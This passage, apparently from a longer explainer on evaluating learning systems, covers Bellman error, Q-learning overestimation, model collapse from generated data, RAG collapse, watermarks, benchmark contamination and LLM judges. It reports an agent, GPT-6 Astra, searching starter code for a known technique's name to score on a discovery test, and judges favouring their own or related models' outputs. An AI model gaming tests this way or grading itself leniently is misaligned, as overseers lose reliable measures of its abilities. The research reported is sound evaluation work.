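Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, showed that the Bellman error is not learnable. By this they mean that no amount of observed data is enough to determine it in general. Their counterexample, which *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (2019) restates, uses two processes in which the agent has no choices to make:

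- The first process has two states. A always leads to B with reward 0. From B, the process either returns to A with reward 1 or stays at B with reward −1, each with probability one half.
- The second process has three states, but two of them, B and B′, look the same to the agent. A leads to either of them with equal probability and reward 0. B always returns to A with reward 1. B′ gives reward −1 and then leads to B or B′ with equal probability.

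In both processes, the agent sees A followed by a run of Bs. Every B in the run comes with a reward of −1 except the last, which comes with 1. The probability that a run has k Bs is 2⁻ᵏ in both, so the two processes could not be told apart even from an infinite record.

Suppose the agent estimates every value as zero. These estimates are correct in the first process, so the Bellman error is zero everywhere. In the second process, B has value 1 and B′ has value −1, so the Bellman error is −1 at B, 1 at B′ and 0 at A. The process spends a third of its time in each state, which makes the mean squared Bellman error 2/3.

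The data do show how well the estimates predict what the agent observes. The average return is zero after A and after an apparent B, so zero is the best estimate for each. In general, the mean squared difference between estimates and observed returns equals the mean squared value error plus a term that the estimates don't affect. Developers can therefore find the estimates with the smallest value error by minimizing that difference, even though they can't tell how large the value error is.

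A developer cannot tell from the data whether the apparent B is one state or two, or which estimates would minimise the Bellman error. In the first process, estimates of zero minimise it. In the second, with a discount factor close to 1, the minimising estimates are about −½ for A and 0 for B. Even if a developer could minimise the Bellman error in the second process, the resulting estimate for A would contradict the observed returns.

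The result depends on the agent's inability to distinguish B from B′. If the record included the true state at each step, it would determine both errors. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) shows that a related quantity, the Bellman risk, is learnable if the distribution of states stabilizes over time. The Bellman risk is an average over what the agent observes, so it cannot reveal differences between states that look identical.

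### Overestimation in Q-learning

Agents that choose actions also need to estimate what each action is worth. Q-learning trains the estimate for an action towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best-looking next action:

target = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum introduces an upward bias. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is, on average, (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or about 0.82. Q-learning then trains the previous action's estimate on this inflated figure, and the excess can spread to the estimates for earlier actions.

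Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, measured overestimation in DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. They compared the trained agents' value estimates with the discounted returns the agents actually achieved. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose far above the real returns, and the scores fell when the overestimation began. In Pong, however, the agent played optimally despite slightly overestimating.

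Double DQN, a remedy for overestimated values, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

The older copy shares many of the current network's errors, so it provides only a partial check. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They reduced overestimation in 42 games by training two sets of estimates, each using the other to value its chosen actions. Making the sets more independent, by giving each its own network and data, reduced overestimation much further and often caused underestimation, but the resulting agents played badly. The researchers still needed real returns to measure the bias.

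### Bellman error in practice

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether Bellman error is a useful guide to accuracy in simulated robots. These simulations have no randomness, so the researchers could calculate the Bellman error exactly, and they estimated the true values by running the policy. They compared a method that minimises Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly trains the estimates towards targets from a frozen earlier version. Some of the data came from the policy under evaluation, and some from versions of it with random noise in their actions. The results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, show how far the two errors can diverge:

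| Training method | Source of data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, as a share of the average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | The policy itself | 0.96 | 3% |
| Direct minimisation | Noisiest version | 0.09 | 50% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The policy itself | 38.96 | 3% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisiest version | 144.04 | 25% |

On the noisiest data, direct minimisation gave a Bellman error about ten times smaller and a value error more than ten times larger. A developer who chose between the methods by Bellman error would pick the less accurate one. However, the two errors were strongly correlated among estimates from a single training method, tested on the policy's own data.

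Errors can also accumulate over long tasks, because each estimate trains on the next. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared estimates with known true values and found that one-step learning produced large errors on long tasks under every setting tried. Standard benchmarks don't include the true optimal values, so *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) measured this accumulation in a custom toy environment. The results suggest that long-range estimates become less accurate when they train on shorter-range estimates that are still changing.

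### Running the policy

The direct test of a value estimate is to run the policy repeatedly from the same state and average the returns. As long as the policy stays fixed during the test, the estimate can't influence the rewards, so the average return is an independent label for it. If each run ends in success (1) or failure (0), the margin for held-out tests applies. With 2,048 runs, that margin is about 3 percentage points, so an estimated success rate of 80% would fail the test if only 70% of the runs succeeded.

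This test takes a lot of computation. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 runs for each of 256 combinations of state and action, or more than 500,000 in total. The test also has to be repeated as training changes the policy and the estimates. In a simulated humanoid running task, *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that one agent's overestimation grew almost linearly over 2 million training steps, with no sign of levelling off.

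Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the direct test to language models in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They examined a critic, a network that estimates how likely a partly written answer is to be correct once finished. They had the language model complete the same partial answer several times independently and counted how many of the finished answers were correct. The success rate often changed sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's estimate barely changed.

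This critic learned from final outcomes, so its own later estimates did not cause the problem. Every point in an answer had the same label, 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not, which pushed the estimates within an answer closer together. Training on only three widely spaced points per answer reduced the mean squared error by 36% at points 30% of the way through. The critic could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones overall, so a test that compared only whole answers could have missed the problem.

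Accurate estimates don't guarantee a good policy. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) reports that, on a humanoid task, an agent that overestimated more often than the paper's own method achieved higher returns. Adding 50 to every action's accurate estimate would make them all wrong without changing which action looks best.

### When nobody has run the policy

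Often the developer has only a fixed dataset from an older policy. Suppose an online shop has never offered discounts above 10%, and a model predicts that a 30% discount would raise average yearly spending from $200 to $250 per customer. The prediction is falsifiable, because the shop could offer the discount and record what people spend. But the existing records cannot refute it, because they would be the same whether the discount would raise spending to $250 or lower it to $150. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states more generally that data which never cover a state provide no information about the reward there.

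The Bellman error can be zero on a dataset even when the value estimates are wrong. Suppose the data contain one step, from state 1 to state 2 with reward 0, and all later rewards are also 0 but aren't in the data. Both states are then worth 0. With γ at 0.9, estimates of 90 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 still give the recorded step a Bellman error of zero, since 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. Estimates of 900 and 1,000 do too. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that wrong estimates with zero error exist whenever the data lack a step that the policy could reach, and conclude that no measure based on such a dataset can be free of failures.

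If the old policy sometimes took the new policy's actions, developers can reweight those records to estimate how the new policy would perform. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use logged data for a more limited check, grouping states by estimated value and testing whether the average one-step target in each group matches the estimate. The true values always pass, so a clear failure shows that the estimates are wrong.

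Wrong estimates can pass too. If the average reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.99, a model that values every state at 100 passes, even if some states are worth 50 and others 150. Van der Laan and Kallus prove an upper bound on the value error that combines the calibration error with the error that would remain after the best rescaling of the estimates. With γ at 0.99, the bound is at least 100 times the sum of these two errors. The bound is looser when the new policy leads to situations that are rare in the data, and it gives no guarantee when those situations are missing.

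## Model outputs in the text and images that later models learn from

A dataset can also lack cases because earlier models helped to write it. Suppose a photo website suggests tags for its users' pictures. Some users accept the suggestions and others type their own, and the site displays both the same way. A developer later downloads the pictures and tags to train a new tagging model, which learns the old model's mistakes as if people had made them. Unlike the owner of the self-trained spam filter, a developer who collects data from the web usually doesn't know which labels came from a model.

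### Tags from an earlier model

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) models this process formally. The first tagging model trains only on human-labelled examples. Each later round adds m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model, and the developer trains a new model on all the data collected so far. The inputs always come from the same distribution, so only the labels can drift.

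The question is how far a bias can grow, such as the share of cooking pictures tagged as showing a woman. The answer depends on the faithfulness error δ, the largest gap between the bias of a model's outputs and the bias of its training data. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the expected bias of every later model stays within this distance of the bias in the human labels:

δ·(m + k)/m

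Suppose people tag 70% of cooking pictures as showing women, each model exaggerates the share in its training data by 2 percentage points, and 80% of new tags come from models. The limit is 2 × 5 = 10 points above the human share, at which models tag 80% of the pictures as showing women. New tags then average 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 78%. A model trained on them again tags 80% as showing women, so the drift stops. Without new human tags, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

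The faithfulness error is small when a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data. If two thirds of the health workers in a set of pictures are nurses, and nothing distinguishes them from doctors, a model is most accurate when it tags everyone as a nurse, which is right 67% of the time. If these tags double the size of the dataset, its share of nurses rises to 83%. A model that instead tags a random two thirds as nurses is right only 56% of the time, but it leaves the share unchanged.

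The model that always answers "nurse" would score 83% instead of 67% on a test set drawn from the enlarged dataset, although it is no better at recognising nurses.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this feedback loop on three tasks. In an image set where half the pictures showed dogs, 90 rounds with 80% model labels raised the share of "dog" predictions by 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold. Gender labels were much less stable. For activities that the original data associated with women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97%, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. For activities associated with men, the share of female predictions fell.

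In the third task, a small language model completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The human text averaged 0.1 per completion. When the model picked words partly at random (sampling), the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the rounds. With beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's limit. Deliberately overfitting the model made it behave more like it was sampling and reduced the final average to 0.8, but its text became less coherent, and the share memorised from the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

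### How a rare category disappears

The loop can also remove a category altogether. Suppose 1% of texts mention a rare disease, and a model trains on 100 random texts. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Suppose also that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, and its successor trains only on 100 of its outputs. If none of the first 100 texts mentioned the disease, none of the outputs will either, and the topic can't return without outside data. Otherwise, it could still disappear in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and almost three quarters after five.

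More data only delays this. With 1,000 texts per round, the disease would almost certainly survive the first round, but a rarer disease, found in 0.1% of texts, would have the same 37% chance of disappearing in that round. Eventually a single category fills the whole dataset, and each category's probability of being the one that survives equals its original frequency.

Neural networks do not exactly reproduce the frequencies in their training data, so they can produce things that were absent from it. A disease missing from the data might reappear in some outputs, but those outputs would be guesses unsupported by data.

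If a developer splits the latest corpus into a training set and a test set, a category missing from the corpus, such as a particular disease, is missing from both. A model that fails on every case of the disease then gets the same score as one that handles them all. Suppose the developer has instead kept 10,000 of the original texts for testing, and about 100 of them concern the disease. Failing on all 100 adds 1 percentage point to the overall error, which is less than the test's margin of error of 1.4 points. If the developer scores those 100 texts separately, the margin grows to about 14 points, but failing on all of them adds 100 points to their error rate, so the test can detect the failure.

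Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this process, called model collapse, widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They described an early stage, in which rare events disappear, and a late stage, in which the outputs have little variety and barely resemble the original data. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset.

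In one experiment, each generation of a language model trained on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 20 to 28 on the original test articles over the generations. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The models generated text with beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto had found less stable than sampling, so the result may overstate the damage from ordinary generated text.

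He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with medical records in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. By the fourth generation trained only on synthetic text, the sampled radiology reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. On another set of clinical notes, the models' perplexity on real text rose from 17 to 787, while they became more confident about synthetic text. Monitoring on data similar to the training set would have suggested that the models were improving.

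Simple measures of variety can also mislead. In notes from an eye clinic, the number of different words grew from 11,195 to 37,456, while terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. These experiments used no human-written text after the first generation, a harsher condition than most hospitals would create.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data on the web usually join the old data instead of replacing them. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on the original test stories kept rising when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. Purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still led to worse models, so the original stories mattered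 as well as the amount of text.

The effect of replacing or accumulating data can be calculated in a simplified linear model. When each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, because each generation's output is a smaller share of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64, so the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

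Rare cases can disappear even when the error stays bounded. In the same research, a model that generated faces from accumulated data kept major differences such as gender but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data also leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions from earlier research. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data counts as collapse. Another requires only that rare data disappear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results if a small, bounded loss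 counts as collapse.

### How little real data is enough

Several recent papers examine how small the share of real data can be without causing collapse. Barzilai and Shamir's *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, collapse is avoidable even as the original data shrink to a vanishing fraction of the pool. It also constructs cases that violate some of these assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly even though the original data remain in the pool. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds a threshold ratio of human to synthetic data above which repeated training settles into a stable region.

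Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) prove in *Lost in Retraining* that one real data point per round is enough to prevent collapse in some simple statistical models, even when the amount of self-generated data in each round approaches infinity. But a model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be very inaccurate. Suppose a shop has an average of 10 customers an hour, and a model of this number retrains each time on a huge set of its own simulated hours plus one real hour. By their formula for this case, its estimate keeps varying around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is no more precise than the average of two real hours.

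King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* mentions ChatGPT and self-driving cars as areas where the result could help. The paper itself is more cautious, noting that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the models it analyses.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a case closer to web scraping. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated data to the pool, and the developer can't tell them apart. For data that follow a bell curve, they prove that the estimates converge to the truth if a fixed share of each new batch, however small, is real. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t works, but 1/√t shrinks too fast.

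The catch is the speed. While less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the estimated average falls as 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, just as it would with purely real data. If the generated share α is more than half, the error falls only as:

1/N^(2(1 − α))

Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of the data is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. At 90%, with the small starting sample used in the simulation, the error rises by a quarter before it begins to fall. If the developer could identify and remove the generated data, a pool of a million samples that was 90% to 95% generated would be worth about a thousand times as many real observations as it is with the generated data left in.

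They also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. With any share of real data, the images became better than the first model's, but they improved more slowly as the share of generated data grew. When that share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a way to limit the damage without identifying the generated text. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they generated than to text they have not seen, so training skips any token the model already gives a probability above some threshold. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), this method allows 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse. It can help preserve rare cases still in the corpus, but it can't restore those already lost.

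### Answers based on a system's own articles

A system can lose variety even if nobody retrains it. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for documents and base their answers on them. If somebody publishes an article based on a chatbot's answer, the chatbot may later find the article and use it as a source.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to simulate what happens when models answer questions from articles that models wrote. The first references were real web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of references. A model then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which became references for the next round.

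Some questions asked for comparisons, such as which streamers are best on the video platform Twitch. Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same people or things. Other questions asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They counted these as collapsed when a language model checked ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers and judged the answers in every pair to be paraphrases of each other. By these criteria, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse.

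They tried three designs. In the first, new articles replaced all the references after each round. In the second, one article replaced one reference per round. In the third, the articles joined a pool that also held the original pages, and a search tool picked the most relevant passages. The results for GPT-5.2 Chat show the share of questions that had collapsed in the first and last rounds:

| Design | Comparisons, first round | Comparisons, last round | Advice, first round | Advice, last round |
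|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all references | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace one per round | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search a growing pool | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

In the first round, before the model had seen any of its own articles, up to a third of the advice questions already met the criterion for collapse, so the loop didn't cause every collapse in the total. In a control without self-written articles, the answers showed only their usual random variation.

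A single article had a large effect in the second design, where 23% of the comparison questions collapsed after one article replaced one reference, compared with 29% after articles replaced them all. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. The model still cited its own articles almost three times as often as the others when the comparison included only references that a language model gave top marks for relevance, organisation and directness. This suggests a preference for its own answers or style, although unmeasured differences in quality could also contribute.

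Agreement among repeated answers is poor evidence here, as it is with majority votes. Nine separate runs of the question about Twitch streamers ended with different names, so chance helped decide which names survived. Someone who saw only the last round of one run could mistake the result for a consensus among sources. Repeating the run from the original pages would reveal the difference. The experiment measured the variety of answers and did not check whether they became less accurate.

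The third design is the most realistic, since the articles have to compete with other pages. But nobody publishes new independent pages during the simulation, and every new article is based on the model's answer to the same question. Commercial systems may also filter out near-duplicates or AI-written pages. Druck and Smith say they have not shown that RAG collapse is already happening, but many of the pages that chatbots cite seem to be AI-written. In June 2026, a detector classified 42.7% of ChatGPT's references for their questions as AI-written, up from 38.9% in January.

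### How much of the web is AI-written

The share is lower for the web as a whole. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on random samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In July 2026, 10% of 10,000 pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. In samples from 2026, the share was around 10% on .com sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

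Older pages lower the overall figure of 10%. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the detector flagged 35%. This estimate is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that false positives account for roughly one percentage point of the overall figure. The Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, reports that a second detector agreed with the first on 96% of pages.

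A share of 35% is below the 50% at which learning slows down in Turgeman and Tirer's theory. However, the 35% is a share of pages, not words, and developers filter what they collect, so the generated share of a training set could be higher or lower.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Developers could avoid much of this uncertainty if generated text carried a mark. Machine translation was one of the first fields to need one, because translation systems learn from web pages available in two languages, and some of those pages are machine translations. In 2011 Google researchers led by Ashish Venugopal described such a watermark. A translation system usually has several candidate translations of similar quality. A secret rule turns each candidate into a string of zeros and ones, and the system outputs one with more ones than expected by chance. Google could then recognise its own translations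 and leave them out of its training data.

A later method watermarks a language model's text through its choice of words. A secret rule marks half the vocabulary as "green", with a different half after each word, and the model chooses green words more often than it otherwise would. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 will be green by chance. If 140 are green, the probability of getting at least that many without a watermark is about one in a hundred million. Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a 20-word text with the same share of green words, the probability is about 6%.

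Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewords half of the 200-word text, the expected number of green words falls to about 120. Unmarked text sometimes reaches that number by chance, so a developer who removed every page with at least 120 green words would also discard about 3,000 of every million human-written pages. A watermark also identifies only text from systems that apply it, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often switch it off.

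Provenance records are attached to a file and describe its origin, sometimes with a digital signature that reveals later changes. They suit photographs better than text, because copying a paragraph into a new page leaves the record behind. A screenshot of a photograph loses the record too. A valid record can show that a certain program generated an image, but an image without one may also be generated.

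When model output carries no identifying mark, developers have to rely on detectors that look for typical AI style. Druck and Smith note that deliberate disguise and unfamiliar models easily fool these detectors. They also describe a case that no detector of AI style could catch, in which a writer asks a chatbot to list the best films of all time and then writes an article about that list in their own words.

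Developers can also test on text archived before generated text became common, as long as the model has not trained on the test itself. Such an archive keeps the rare categories of its time but contains nothing about a disease discovered last year. Testing a model on that disease requires new cases that people have checked.

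## Test sets and graders that depend on the model being tested

Even new cases that people have checked make a fair test only if the model has not trained on them. An evaluation can also lose its independence if its inputs contain the measurements that define the correct answer, or if the model or a closely related one decides which answers are right. In each case, a model can score well without the ability the test was meant to measure.

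### Test questions in the training data

Developers publish standard test sets, called benchmarks, so that others can compare models on the same questions. If the questions and answers are on the web, they may end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination and can inflate the model's score. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, which is higher than a model that answers 70% correctly without having seen any of the questions.

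A model that can complete test questions from their opening words, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B could with MATH-500, has probably trained on them. A model that can't may still have trained on a translation or a paraphrase. Questions written after the training data ended are safer. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) suggests that language models could keep constructing new tasks, but if they also supply the answers, those answers may not be independent labels. Developers can also train a model for a benchmark without having its questions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

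Training data can compromise a test by including an idea the model is supposed to discover, as well as by including an answer key. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a test built by the research group Epoch AI. The test measures whether an AI agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper, so it works only for models that have never seen the paper. Before the write-up was finished, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. It had searched the starting code for the technique's abbreviation, "SDPO", and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. For that model, the test measured the ability to implement a known idea rather than discover one.

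### Inputs that already define the answer

A test with correct labels and no leaked questions can still be too easy. Doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with the SOFA score, which rates how badly six organ systems are failing. The liver score depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. It is 0 for levels up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre and rises in steps to 4 for levels above 11.9. If a dataset includes bilirubin as an input and the liver score as the target, a model only has to learn these thresholds.

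Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, call such a prediction circular. They cite a review of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis. All but one took their labels from fixed rules of this kind, and their datasets included the measurements the rules use.

To detect the problem, they use generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input (and sometimes for pairs of inputs). Anyone can plot a curve to see what its input contributes. Their test has two steps:

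1. Fit a model to every possible subset of the inputs, and look for the simplest one that reproduces the labels almost perfectly. The measure of fit, D², runs from 0% for a model that always predicts the average to 100% for a perfect match.
2. Fit a model to all the inputs together, and check that the curves for the inputs outside that subset are flat at zero.

They applied this to records of 620 intensive care patients, using bilirubin and four other measurements that correlate with the liver score. Bilirubin alone gave a D² of 100%. The other four gave 26% without bilirubin, so they contained some information about the liver, but their curves went flat once bilirubin was included.

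The same test works on a trained model whose training data are unknown, because the model's predictions can replace the labels. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network on 45 measurements, and it predicted the liver score with 98.1% accuracy on 80,671 test points. An additive model with bilirubin among its inputs reproduced the network's predictions with a D² of 99%, and the other inputs again contributed nothing. The 98.1% correctly measures how well the network applies the bilirubin thresholds, a task that needs only a five-row table. It is not evidence that the network would recognise a failing liver in a patient whose bilirubin nobody had measured.

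A second example shows the effect of removing the input that defines the labels. The task was to find earlier patents relevant to a new one, and a patent was labelled relevant if the applicant or an examiner had cited it or if it belonged to the same patent family. A network that received this citation information had an F1 score of 100%. (F1 combines the share of relevant patents that a system finds with the share of its finds that are relevant.) When Hagmann and Riezler set the citation inputs to zero, its score fell to 0%. A network trained only on the similarity of the texts scored 75.9%. The drop to zero is partly an artefact, since a zero in those inputs means "not cited" and the network was applying the rule correctly. But somebody preparing a new application doesn't yet have the examiner's citations, so the network would fail in the same way in use.

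Searching every subset becomes impractical with many inputs. Five inputs have 32 subsets, but 45 have about 35 trillion, so the researchers first narrowed the list by correlation. It is easier to ask whoever built the dataset how they defined the labels, and Hagmann and Riezler want dataset providers to disclose this.

### A grader with the same mistakes

Essays, medical advice and research papers have no answer key, and paying experts to grade them is slow. Developers therefore often use a language model as the grader, or "judge". Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions. The judge accepts all of its correct answers, but on half of the remaining questions it shares the model's mistaken belief and accepts the wrong answer too. Measured accuracy is then:

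80% + ½ × 20% = 90%

More questions only narrow the margin around the wrong figure, as in the earlier case where the model supplied half of the labels. With 10,000 questions, the formula for held-out tests gives a range of 88.6% to 91.4%. A misconception that both models learned, perhaps from the same web pages, is enough to make the figure wrong here, even though nobody copied the model's answers into the answer key.

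Shared mistakes can also make a judge rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the developer corrects the model's answers on 5% of the questions, where the judge makes the same mistakes as the original model. True accuracy rises to 85%, but the judge rejects the new answers, so measured accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general version for questions with two possible answers. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some other questions, grading by the judge's answers exactly reverses the true ranking. In a realistic test, they graded ten leading models with Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the benchmark MMLU correctly, and the resulting order was very different from the true one.

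Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. But if a judge agrees with the truth at a rate of r, its score for a model can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, a ranking of two models is safe only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). The judge in the worked example agrees with the truth on 90% of questions, so the difference must exceed 20 points. A judge that approved every answer would agree with the truth 95% of the time on a model that is right 95% of the time.

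An agreement rate may rest on fewer human labels than it seems to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement on 54 sets of code, but human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with correcting judges for preferring long answers. The correction helped on a benchmark with human labels where length was irrelevant to quality. On the Nectar dataset, the share of the two best answers that the method recovered fell from 58% to 52%. Nectar's reference ranking came from GPT-4, which favors detailed answers, so the corrected scores may have been worse or just less like GPT-4's. However, the correction also hurt on a set of summaries that people had scored, because the better summaries were longer.

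### Preference for a model's own outputs

A judge that scores its own answers higher than a rival's isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. Recent studies separate the two explanations by using tasks where a program can determine the truth. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models both write answers and judge them. On LiveCodeBench, the judges had to decide whether each program met the requirements in 5,685 tests, and the actual test results provided the ground truth. The researchers looked only at failures and calculated:

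self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient towards everyone also gets a ratio of 1. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Share of all verdicts that were correct | Self-preference ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 (16.6–24.6) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 (4.9–7.2) |
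| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 2.2 (2.0–2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 (1.6–2.0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1.0 (0.9–1.0) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) |

The most accurate judge had the highest ratio. An accurate judge passes very few of other models' failures, and dividing by that small number gives a large ratio. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest group. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

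They also measured how much self-preference changes scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. Llama models showed no clear preference for themselves. These figures are less certain than the ones for code, because no program can grade medical advice and the reference was a majority vote of five models.

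Voting by a panel of judges reduced self-preference on IFEval without eliminating it. Suppose each of three judges passes a wrong answer 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority passes it about 22% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%, and their agreement would look like confirmation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives evidence of shared mistakes. Model judges' ratings of a model's behavior matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

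Excluding a model from judging its own outputs may not be enough to prevent bias, because judges from the same model family can favour them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has no judge score its own outputs, so it can examine this family preference separately from self-preference.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of AI research, gave nine agents 15 open scientific problems each and used one of the agents, GPT-6 Astra, to grade the resulting papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions that scientists had set, and only 21 passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, wrote another six.

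*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a judge from another company. The new judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some evidence that favouritism doesn't explain the ranking, although the sample was small. It also passed twice as many papers, so the claim that few papers pass depends much more on the choice of judge than the ranking does.

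Judges are improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how many errors models could find in economic policy research. On cases with one error each, the share found by the best models rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. This is strong evidence for the kinds of error in their catalogue, because the benchmark had an answer key. Such a key is harder to build for other judgements, such as whether a research idea is new. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the setup can lead to very different verdicts on that question.

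### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

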